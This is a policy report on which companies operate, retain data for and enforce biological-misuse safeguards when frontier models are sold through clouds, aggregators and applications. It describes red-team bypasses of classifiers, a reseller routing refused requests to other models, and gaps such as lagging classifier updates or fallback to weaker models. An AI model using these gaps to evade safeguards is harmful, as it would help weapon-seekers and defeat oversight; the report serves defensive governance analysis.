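# Who is responsible for biological misuse safeguards when frontier AI models are sold through clouds and intermediaries

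## How frontier models reach users, and which safeguards can stop biological misuse

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, sell access to them through several channels. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run their own products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, but many people reach the same models through a cloud company, a service that resells many models, or an application whose maker pays to use the model. Biological misuse is the use of such a model to help make, alter or release a pathogen or toxin as a weapon. Developers guard against it with several safeguards, each of which depends on something specific, such as control of the computers that run the model, a store of past requests, or knowledge of who is asking. One company has all of these when a developer runs its own product, but in other channels two, three or four companies may share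 them, which makes it hard to tell who must stop a dangerous request and who is able to.

### One request, seven routes

Suppose someone asks a model for help in making a dangerous virus spread more easily. If they use the developer's own product, the company that trained the model also runs it, sets the rules for storing the conversation and holds the user's account. It may not know the person's real name, but it can try to find out without going through another company.

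The same person could instead use a cloud platform, which sells access to models from several developers. Sometimes the developer still runs the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered it in two ways (AWS, 2026). One was Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and AWS bills for. Requests made this way still go to Anthropic's systems, though the customer's commercial relationship is partly with AWS.

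The other way was Amazon Bedrock, which keeps the customer's data within AWS infrastructure. A cloud platform that runs the model and returns its answers is the inference operator, and the developer may never see the request. In that case, any check on the text has to work inside the cloud's systems. Under its safety policy, Anthropic must document how its models meet its safeguard standard in a partner's environment. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) confirms that this documentation exists but is confidential, so outsiders cannot check it.

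An API (application programming interface) lets one piece of software send requests to another. An API aggregator is an additional intermediary that offers many developers' models through one account. It passes each request to a developer or a cloud, which sees the aggregator's account but not the person who made the request. A refusal by one model is also less effective here, because the user can switch to another model by changing a setting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a covert reseller platform that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. The platform was popular with virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

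A person may also use an application, such as a research assistant for laboratories, without knowing which model it runs on. The application maker is the customer, which holds the account and signs the terms, and the person typing is the end user. Application makers usually add their own instructions to every request, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that these could be a way around the model's guardrails. OpenAI therefore trains its models to rank its own instructions above the application maker's, and the application maker's above the end user's. These routes can also be combined, as when an application maker buys access from an aggregator that buys it from a cloud.

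Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The customer trains a copy further on the customer's own data, becoming a downstream modifier, and this training can alter the model's refusals as well as its knowledge. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report names fine-tuning as a form of access that may make safeguards harder to enforce, and commits the company to a new assessment before offering it.

Finally, the person may send the request to an open-weight model. Its developer has published the weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), so any hosting company can download and run them. The host is the inference operator, and the original developer can't see the request or shut off the model.

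### Why biology has safeguards of its own

Developers police many kinds of misuse, from fraud to malware, and treat biology more strictly than most. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons. First, an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, unlike one with a weapon whose effects stay local. Second, cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and easily bought equipment have reduced the practical obstacles that used to hold amateurs back. The remaining protection therefore depends more on their lack of know-how, and a language model can supply that know-how.

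In 2025, the evidence on whether models give enough help with biological weapons to matter was mixed. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those who had only the internet. But drafting a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. An earlier laboratory pilot found no benefit from Claude, though it had only eight participants and used simple protocols, and the people without the model did surprisingly well.

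Anthropic and OpenAI both took precautions before it was clear whether their models could help people make biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under the heightened protections described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. In August 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

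The assessments have since become firmer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant help that they could not find elsewhere. SecureBio, which builds tests of biological capability, reports in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that models' scores are still rising from one generation to the next, even when refusals lower the score.

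Anthropic now sells its strongest model in two configurations, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of biology, while Mythos is open only to vetted organisations. Anthropic has used this split since it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It also attaches extra rules on data retention, review and access to some models, which it calls Covered Models, wherever they are sold. AWS (2026) lists Fable 5.1 as a Covered Model. OpenAI relies on a model trained to refuse, with classifiers around it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk.

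### What each layer needs in order to work

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse every request for help with weaponisation, and to withhold detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, meaning research that could help make either a vaccine or a weapon. This training is stored in the model's weights, so it works on any cloud or host as long as nobody alters them. But some companies copy a stronger model's abilities by training a new model on its answers, a method called distillation, and Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not carry over to such copies.

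Refusals alone also do not stop every attack. OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning model on difficult prompts written by attackers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. The model responded safely about 92 per cent of the time, and OpenAI was relying on other safeguards for the rest. GPT-6 Astra resists such attacks much better than its predecessors, but OpenAI still describes refusal as one of several safeguards.

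A real-time classifier is a separate AI system that checks a request or an answer as it is made. OpenAI's version for GPT-5 has two stages. A fast model checks whether the text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model assigns the answer to a threat category and determines whether the user may see it. On a deliberately hard test set, the reasoning model caught 84 per cent of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted those false alarms to catch more dangerous material.

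Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 sends flagged requests to a weaker model, Opus 5, instead of refusing them. At launch it flagged almost every biology question. An update in August 2026 cut these transfers by about 85 per cent, mostly by no longer flagging everyday health and classroom questions, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

A classifier works only if it sees the request before the model's answer is released and something can hold that answer back. This requires control of inference, the running of the model, which the inference operator has. An intermediary, meaning any company between the inference operator and the end user, can add its own classifier, but it will cover only the traffic that passes through that company. These safeguards are not part of the model's weights, which is why Anthropic counts theft of the weights as a way to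 obtain its model without the protections.

Well-built classifiers are hard to get past. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version of Anthropic's classifiers on at least one of eight forbidden questions, but only four did so on all eight, each after an estimated 33 hours or more. The questions were about chemical weapons, though, and the classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller.

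Judging a user's intent is harder. In two cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, researchers in state research programmes used Claude to work on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. The biological classifier let most of this work through, as intended, because Anthropic had built it to keep known weapons of mass harm away from novices. The text of such requests does not reliably show whether a project is meant to produce a painkiller or a weapon. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

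Cross-request monitoring is used to find misuse that shows only across many requests, sessions or accounts. In its 2025 threat model, Anthropic assumes that a would-be attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, any one of which might look innocent. Analysis run afterwards can also use a larger, slower model because no user is waiting, but it needs stored traffic. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Under zero data retention (ZDR), where no one stores prompts and answers after processing, OpenAI still screened each GPT-5 answer for biological risk but kept no text for a later search.

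How much this layer adds in biology is debatable. In 2025 OpenAI judged the risk from users gathering harmless-looking pieces over many sessions to be low, because novices in its tests gained little. Anthropic's 2026 report treats at least basic data retention as necessary for safe access, but it was describing trained scientists, some of them in state programmes, who knew how to make their work look routine, and retained data matters much more against them than against novices.

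Account enforcement means warning, restricting or banning people who keep making harmful requests. It requires knowing that today's request and last week's came from the same person. OpenAI cited this safeguard after the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found an attack that got through every layer of protection around GPT-5. The company began fixing the vulnerability and said that anyone developing the attack in practice would have triggered numerous alerts and been banned. That is a fair defence for ChatGPT, where the alerts accumulate against one account, but a weaker one when users reach the model through an intermediary. OpenAI concedes in the same document that it can struggle to tell whether an API customer is seeking harmful biological information or one of that customer's end users is doing so unnoticed. To address this, it introduced a safety identifier, a stable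 code that an application sends with each request so that OpenAI can trace and block one end user without cutting off the rest.

Anthropic investigated one account that turned out to be a relay reselling access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. Banning such an account shuts out every customer at once, and the developer learns very little about who they were.

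Vetted access, by contrast, loosens the safeguards for researchers with a good reason to need more, and someone has to vet them. In 2025 Anthropic's staff manually reviewed organisations' legitimacy, compliance with the company's policies and information security. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers approved professionals models with more permissive biology settings. OpenAI similarly planned for GPT-5 to give approved customers detailed answers to dual-use questions while still blocking weaponisation. Exempted access is also a target for theft, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked access keys, especially those of exempted organisations. If an exempted customer resells or shares its access, someone must also make sure that the looser settings reach only the people who passed the check.

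### Five meanings of responsibility

Responsibility for these safeguards may mean any of five things: operation (who runs the classifier and can stop an answer); custody of the records (who stores the traffic, and who searches and reviews it); contract (what each company has promised the next one in the chain); identity (who knows the end user); and legal duty (what a statute or regulator demands, and of whom).

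The first four largely coincide on a developer's own product, but they can separate when the request about the virus goes through an application built on a model that a cloud platform runs. The cloud can block the answer, but only the application maker knows who asked. The developer may never see the request or the answer, even if it wrote the usage policy that everyone signed. A contract can also require an application maker to prevent misuse that it has no technical means of detecting, and a cloud may be well placed to detect misuse that no law requires it to look for.

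The table sets out what each layer requires on each route, whichever company supplies it.

| Route | Refusal training | Real-time classifiers | Cross-request monitoring | Account enforcement | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | Unaltered weights | Control of the developer's servers | Stored conversations | Account details, and a way to link repeat accounts | A check on the individual or their institution |
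| Cloud, developer runs the model | Unaltered weights | Control of the developer's servers | Stored traffic, sorted by cloud customer | A link from each request to a cloud account | A check on the cloud customer |
| Cloud runs the model itself | Unaltered weights on the cloud's servers | Control of the cloud's servers | Traffic stored in the cloud, and permission to search it | The cloud's account records | A check on the cloud customer, and settings that differ by customer |
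| API aggregator | Unaltered weights wherever the request ends up | Control of inference, or a filter at the aggregator | Stored traffic, separable by the aggregator's customers | A stable code for each of the aggregator's customers | A check that reaches past the aggregator's own account |
| Application | Refusals that hold under the application's instructions | Control of inference, or a filter in the application | Stored traffic, separable by end user | A stable code for each end user | A check on the application maker and on its end users |
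| Fine-tuned copy | Refusals that survive the further training | Control of the servers that run the copy | Stored traffic from the copy | Records of the modifier and of the copy's users | A check on the modifier and on the copy's users |
| Hosted open-weight model | Refusals in the published weights, left intact | Control of the host's servers | Traffic stored by the host | The host's account records | A check by the host, or by someone acting for it |

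## Who runs the model and its real-time biological safeguards on each cloud

Operational control is the power to block a model's answer before the user receives it. Two companies can share this control when one runs the biological classifier beside the model and the other writes the classifier and decides how strict it should be. Owning the computers, billing the customer, or acting as "data processor" (the privacy-law term for a company that handles information on a customer's behalf) does not by itself give a company operational control, because it can do all three without its software ever checking an answer.

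AWS is in roughly that position with Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. When the service launched in May 2026, AWS (2026) stated that customers' data was processed outside AWS's security boundary. Workspaces that customers have opened since 18 September run on AWS's computers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, but Anthropic still operates the service. The two companies also describe the data processing differently, although this doesn't affect who can stop an answer. Anthropic says it is the processor of prompts and answers, while AWS handles billing and identity details. AWS describes both companies as independent data processors.

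AWS checks each customer's credentials before a request goes to Anthropic, so it could block a whole account. But it could not use that check to allow a student's question about vaccines while blocking a question about a weapon from the same account. That requires a check on the text, which takes place on a system Anthropic runs.

### Where Anthropic runs Claude on another company's cloud

Microsoft sells models from several developers through Microsoft Foundry, part of its Azure cloud. Customers can deploy Claude there in two forms, which Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* labels "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic operates the service in both forms, and the labels refer only to whose computers it runs on. Microsoft gives the same account in its launch announcement. Anthropic runs inference, processes the data and guarantees the level of service, while customers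 log in through Microsoft and pay through their Azure bill.

The Azure-hosted form provides some of the best public evidence of who runs the classifiers on a cloud. Prompts and answers stay on Azure, but the safety classifiers' scores go to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic can therefore monitor how its classifiers perform on Microsoft's hardware, and as the operator it should be able to replace them without waiting for Microsoft. The guide refers to safety classifiers without singling out biology.

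On Foundry, Anthropic offers Fable and Mythos, the models with the strictest biology safeguards, only on its own infrastructure, while some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Microsoft's. The guide gives no reason. Anthropic lets other companies run Fable and Mythos elsewhere, so the reason can't be a general rule against doing so.

Google Cloud also sells Claude in two forms, "Anthropic managed" and "Google managed". Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* explains that in the Anthropic-managed form, inference runs on Google's cloud and Google bills the customer, but customers use Anthropic's platform. This closely resembles the Azure-hosted arrangement. Google supplies the hardware and the account, and Anthropic is the company in a position to run and change the classifier.

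### Where the cloud runs Claude itself

AWS runs the model on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* states that Anthropic's staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs it, which means they cannot stop a request. According to OpenAI's guide to using its models on Bedrock, AWS's own staff cannot log in to the machines behind Mantle, one of Bedrock's two entry points. AWS still has operational control because it operates those machines and the software on them, and a classifier can check a conversation without anyone at AWS reading it.

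A biological classifier runs on Bedrock. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the technical page for the model, lists blocking classifiers for dual-use content in cybersecurity and biology, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists them for cybersecurity and life sciences. When a classifier blocks a request, the customer's software receives a refusal labeled with the type of content. This can happen before the model starts work or partway through an answer. Models often send an answer piece by piece as they write it, so a block partway through may cut the answer short after some of the text has already reached the user.

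AWS does not say on the Fable 5 page who wrote or maintains these classifiers, but the evidence points to Anthropic. In its 2025 report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic described its real-time classifiers as "consistent across environments", including those of third parties. The classifiers then dealt only with biological weapons, so this is one of the few public statements about cloud safeguards specific to biology. It also goes further than Anthropic's safety policy, which allowed a partner's environment to have different safeguards.

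Anthropic said two other safeguards, monitoring of past traffic and "rapid response" to new jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), would cover every environment, but with "some technical implementation differences", which it did not describe. Rapid response matters more for operational control. When someone finds a new jailbreak, a language model writes many variations on it, and Anthropic trains the classifier to block them, aiming to finish within days or weeks. On Bedrock, the improved classifier must then be installed on servers that Anthropic cannot enter.

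There is no public information on who has the final say over which version of the classifier runs on AWS. AWS must run whatever Anthropic supplies, and it presumably has the technical means to delay an update or switch the classifier off. The 2025 report offers some reassurance that a lone employee could not do so. Anthropic required partners to have more than one person review code changes, to control approvals for model deployments and to keep audit logs. But it imposed those rules to prevent theft of the model's weights, and it did not say whether they also covered the classifiers. The report also predates Fable, whose classifiers block far more than those of Opus 4 did.

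Google's arrangement is similar for the Google-managed form of Claude. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* describes this as a service that Google operates and whose data handling Google governs. The documentation is clearer here about whose filters are in use. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that Google adds to check images in requests for child sexual abuse material, and distinguishes it from the trust and safety filters "shipped directly with Anthropic's models". Google does not list what those filters cover or explain who may alter them once they are on its servers.

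A cloud can also put its own check in front of a model it did not train. For example, Google cancels a request when its image classifier flags it. Google could presumably screen questions about pathogens the same way, but it relies on the filters that come with Claude for those.

Clouds handle blocked requests differently, even if they use the same classifier. Foundry and the Google-managed service do not support the server setting that passes a blocked request to a weaker Claude model, so the customer's software has to resend it. AWS advises Bedrock customers to write software that can handle refusals. Each approach withholds Fable's answer, but a customer who resends the request chooses which model receives it.

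### OpenAI's models on Bedrock and Azure

OpenAI's models also run on AWS's infrastructure when customers buy them through Bedrock. OpenAI writes that AWS manages access to the models, billing and "operational controls", and that AWS does not share prompts or answers with OpenAI under two data-retention settings, including the default. In those cases OpenAI cannot check the text on its own servers, so if OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor for GPT-5 covers these customers, AWS must be running it.

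OpenAI's guide does not mention a biological classifier. AWS does run some kind of classifier, because its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping classifier-flagged traffic from every OpenAI model except a few open-weight ones. But that rule doesn't establish who built the classifier, whether it looks for biology, or whether it blocks an answer or only marks it for later analysis. There is a published statement about blocking biology requests for Claude on Bedrock, but a customer who wanted the same assurance about GPT-6 Astra would have to ask AWS or OpenAI.

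Microsoft has the main role on Azure. It says that it designed and operates the models Azure sells, including OpenAI's. Microsoft explains in its transparency note that it combines OpenAI's models with abuse-detection systems and with Guardrails (formerly called content filters), which it developed itself. The models come with their refusal training, but it is unclear from this description whether the real-time biology monitor that OpenAI describes for its own products also runs on Azure.

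A Microsoft Foundry customer who switches from an OpenAI model to Claude may keep the same Azure account and bill, but responsibility for stopping a dangerous answer moves from Microsoft to Anthropic.

| Route | Whose computers | Who runs inference | Whose biological classifier | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS's, for newer workspaces | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
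| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Microsoft's | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Google's | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google's | Google | Probably Anthropic's, supplied with the model | Anthropic writes it; Google's powers are unclear |
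| Claude on Bedrock | AWS's | AWS | Probably Anthropic's | Anthropic writes it; AWS's powers are unclear |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS's | AWS | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft's | Microsoft | Microsoft's general filters; unclear whether OpenAI's biology monitor also runs | Microsoft, for its own filters; customers can adjust the thresholds |

### Configurable filters and biological classifiers

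Bedrock and Azure both offer products called Guardrails, but neither should be counted as the cloud's safeguard against biological misuse. AWS supplies and runs its version, which it lists among the "AWS-managed features" available with Fable 5, but the customer decides what to block. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* says customers can use it to define unwanted topics, set content-filtering thresholds and remove sensitive information. Its purpose is to help application makers control their own applications.

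A company with a study tool for schools could use an optional filter to block all discussion of growing pathogens, which would give it some protection against a malicious pupil. But a malicious customer can leave the filter off. A developer's classifier has to work against both, so it must not depend on the customer's choices.

Azure's Guardrails are closer to a fixed safeguard. Every customer can change how severe content must be before the filter acts, but turning the filter partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval. Only customers that a Microsoft account team manages, or that belong to an eligible programme, can apply. Microsoft still leaves a good deal to the customer. It warns in its transparency note that GPT-5.4 is more likely than earlier versions to produce explicit material and, when summarising, harmful content, and it recommends that customers check their filter settings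 before launch.

A developer also designs its biological classifier around what a particular model can do. Anthropic lets the weaker Opus 5 answer virology questions that it blocks for Fable 5, so a filter with one setting for every model would be too strict for Opus or too lax for Fable. Anthropic built its first biological classifiers from a document it calls a constitution, which sorts uses of the model into prohibited, permissible but sensitive, and clearly harmless. It generated example conversations for each group, trained the classifiers on them, and had people try to break the trained classifiers. An application maker who adds "biological weapons" to a list of banned topics does none of this design, training or testing.

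In its 2025 report, Anthropic reserved the power to exempt vetted organisations from particular classifier actions, and to turn the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse. It described these access controls as uniform across environments. AWS tells public-sector customers that some restrictions on model use generally are absolute, while others may be open to an approval or exception process with the provider. By contrast, customers can loosen their own Bedrock Guardrails whenever they like.

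### The August 2026 biology retuning

Anthropic's update to Fable 5's biology safeguards on 7 August 2026 helps show who controls a classifier in practice. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would still generally block harmful and dual-use requests. It measured a resulting 85 per cent drop in fallbacks (transfers to Opus 5) "across our product surfaces".

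It is unclear whether the change reached every cloud at once. "Our product surfaces" most naturally means Anthropic's own products, though it could also cover Claude when sold by other companies. The 85 per cent figure is also a poor guide to what customers on some clouds would have noticed, because it counts fallbacks. On Foundry or the Google-managed service, a fallback happens only if the customer has written software for it, so customers there would have noticed fewer refusals, if anything.

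The hosting arrangements suggest that a delay was possible on Bedrock and the Google-managed service, where the cloud provider would have had to start running the retrained classifier. Anthropic could install it directly wherever it operates the service, including its Foundry deployments. AWS tells customers that new Claude features usually reach Claude Platform on AWS the same day as Anthropic's own service, while their arrival on Bedrock depends on AWS's timetable. This comparison covers product features, and safeguards may well arrive faster, but it shows that the two services update on different schedules.

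On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same 85 per cent reduction in biology interventions as part of a package that included new models. Someone using Fable 5 through a cloud could therefore have had the narrower classifier from August, or received it only after switching to a newer model in September.

If some clouds did lag in August, the harm was probably small. The update made the classifier less strict, so a late cloud would have kept refusing harmless questions for a little longer. A delay in making a classifier stricter would be much worse. An attacker who knew of a jailbreak could look for a cloud that had not yet fixed it, so the strength of the safeguard would depend on the slowest company to update.

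### Fable 5's return to Bedrock

An episode in June 2026 involved a stricter classifier, but it concerned cyber misuse, not biology. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of the researchers' report and on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

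Anthropic judged the flaw to be minor. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same weaknesses, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration code. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. It does not say whether the researchers tested them on its own service, a cloud or both.

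The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 to its own products the next day and to "re-enable" it on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry as quickly as possible. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, chief information security officer Amy Herzog announced that the model would return to Bedrock "starting tomorrow". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), dated 1 July, describes trying the model on Bedrock after service resumed.

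Herzog added that AWS's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their faults, had worked with Anthropic to further improve Fable's protections. Anthropic still trained the new classifier, and it described the decision to restore access on the clouds as its own, even though only AWS could run the model on Bedrock. Herzog also wrote that a blocked request automatically goes to Opus 4.8, but according to AWS's technical page, customers should expect a refusal.

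The speed of the return shows that a new classifier can reach a cloud-operated service almost as soon as it reaches the developer's own. In this unusual case, though, nobody could use the model until the fix was ready, so there was no period in which Anthropic's customers had the new classifier and Bedrock's still had the old one. Responding to a biological jailbreak discovered while Fable was on sale everywhere would be harder, because Anthropic and the clouds would have to replace the classifier while people were using the model.

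Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its cybersecurity programme. Under the proposal, severity would depend on how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it assists, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. Its examples are attacks on power grids and banks, but the same criteria would make sense for biology. On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the promise would also depend on how quickly AWS and Google deploy the fix.

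## Who keeps, searches and reviews the record of use

A classifier can block an answer without anyone keeping a record of the conversation. If a company does keep a record, there are four jobs involved: custody (storing the prompts and answers), automated analysis (running software over the stored text to look for suspicious patterns), human review (reading what the software flags) and enforcement (warning, restricting or suspending the customer). Different companies can do these jobs for the same request. The rules on who does them changed several times between June and December 2026, so an account accurate in June could be wrong by October.

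### How the rules changed in 2026

In early 2026, some business customers used Claude under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic still kept its safety classifier results for these customers and could keep text when needed to combat misuse, but it had no general store of their conversations to search. It finished an internal report on data retention on 29 March. By 5 May, according to updates to its safety roadmap, the company had started a major project to change its practices for certain future models.

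Since the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required every prompt and answer to be kept for 30 days on every platform that sells these models. Consumer accounts already worked this way, so the change affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's employees cannot read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The text is deleted after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Flagged material that breaks Anthropic's usage policy can be kept for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

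By December the rule covered six models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5 and Mythos 5, version 5.1 of each from 31 August, and version 5.2 of each from 9 November. The customer's existing retention terms still apply to older and weaker Claude models.

Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs the model, first applied the rule by sending data to Anthropic. At launch, AWS told customers that they had to turn on the setting "provider_data_share" to use Fable 5, and warned that their data would then leave AWS's security boundary. The mid-June version of AWS's *Data retention* confirmed that Anthropic would receive the prompts and answers. The arrangement lasted three days, until Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June because of the US export controls.

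By late October AWS had replaced its older sharing setting with one called "aws_review". According to the newer version of AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps traffic under this setting for up to 30 days, and its own staff may read it. AWS does this because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, but AWS passes no content to Anthropic. The older setting still exists but no longer causes any sharing.

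The exact date of this change is unclear. The July version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* already said that Bedrock data "stays in AWS", but it also described the June start date as still to come, so that wording may be older than July. AWS may have switched when Fable 5 returned to Bedrock on 1 July, or the two companies may have been describing the same data differently from the start.

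Google did not make the same change. Google Cloud still tells customers that they must let it share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring in order to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor customers without giving OpenAI's staff access to their conversations. The customer stores the traffic on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's software searches for patterns across related conversations. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but does not see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

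Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the customer can keep the traffic in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, while automated systems search a rolling window of it for stolen credentials and attempts to develop "offensive cyber or biological capabilities". Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and Anthropic's staff need not review anything. This is one of the few public descriptions of such monitoring to mention biology.

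Until the new system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers Fable with zero data retention (ZDR). The offer covers their own internal business applications, and some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. On Bedrock, AWS set 31 December 2026 as the last day of the offer. For these customers, Anthropic has suspended the retention it called essential in June. The real-time classifiers still work, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer if someone misuses it. But if dangerous biology work shows only across many conversations, no one has been able to find it among these customers since September. Anthropic presumably judged that established companies with security departments were unlikely to be the source of such work.

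### What was running by December

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta on 24 November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Eligible organisations can use it on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft Foundry is "coming soon" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). AWS operates the safeguards on Bedrock and Google operates them on the service it manages, so the data never leaves the cloud (Pogorelec, 2026).

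When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from storage or feed into its existing alert software. The case contains no prompts or answers, so a reviewer who wants to know what the person asked has to look in the customer's own logs.

By late November, OpenAI had also moved Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing beyond preview, listing it among its data controls for approved customers, with a setup guide and a technical white paper. For customers without special approval, OpenAI can still keep abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

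### Who does each job on each cloud

The table shows the position in December 2026 for customers without an exemption, and then for the two newer designs.

| Route | Custody | Automated analysis | Human review | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered Models from Anthropic, or on Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Covered Models on Bedrock | AWS, up to 30 days | AWS | AWS | AWS |
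| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | AWS | AWS describes none | AWS |
| Covered Models on Google's platform | Google, up to 30 days; Anthropic's share is unclear | Google and Anthropic | Google; Anthropic's part is unclear | Google |
| Models sold by Azure, including OpenAI's | Microsoft, up to 30 days | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Covered Models in Foundry | Anthropic, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
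| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | Anthropic, or the cloud where it runs the model | Customer | Customer; the provider's part is unclear |
| Private Safety Processing | Customer, or OpenAI without the keys | OpenAI | Customer | OpenAI, from the category and severity |

For Fable on Bedrock, AWS keeps the record of use, searches it, reviews it and acts on violations. Its software searches the stored traffic, and its staff may read what a classifier has flagged. If they suspect a violation, AWS may ask the account holder about it by email, and it can suspend a customer who breaks the rules or fails to reply. It is unclear from AWS's documentation whether Anthropic learns of the suspension. If it doesn't, a customer suspended for suspicious virology work could open an account directly with Anthropic and start with a clean history.

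The Bedrock record also has a gap that matters particularly for biology. When Fable's classifiers block a virology question, the customer's software can resend it to a weaker Claude model, such as Opus 4.8. Bedrock does not retain Opus 4.8 traffic, whatever setting the customer chooses, so AWS would keep the question sent to Fable but not Opus's answer.

The record for OpenAI's models on Bedrock is less complete, because AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. That may be enough to catch someone who makes one obviously dangerous request after another. It is much less useful against someone who divides a project into innocent-looking questions, because AWS discards questions that aren't flagged.

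Google's rules depend on which company made the model. For most of its own models, Google may log a customer's prompts only if its classifiers find something suspicious, and it can keep them for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated Google Cloud master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Google logs more for what it calls Google Frontier Models, so far only a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity limits. For these, Google may keep prompts and answers inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days and search them automatically, but its staff do not read them if the customer has a master agreement.

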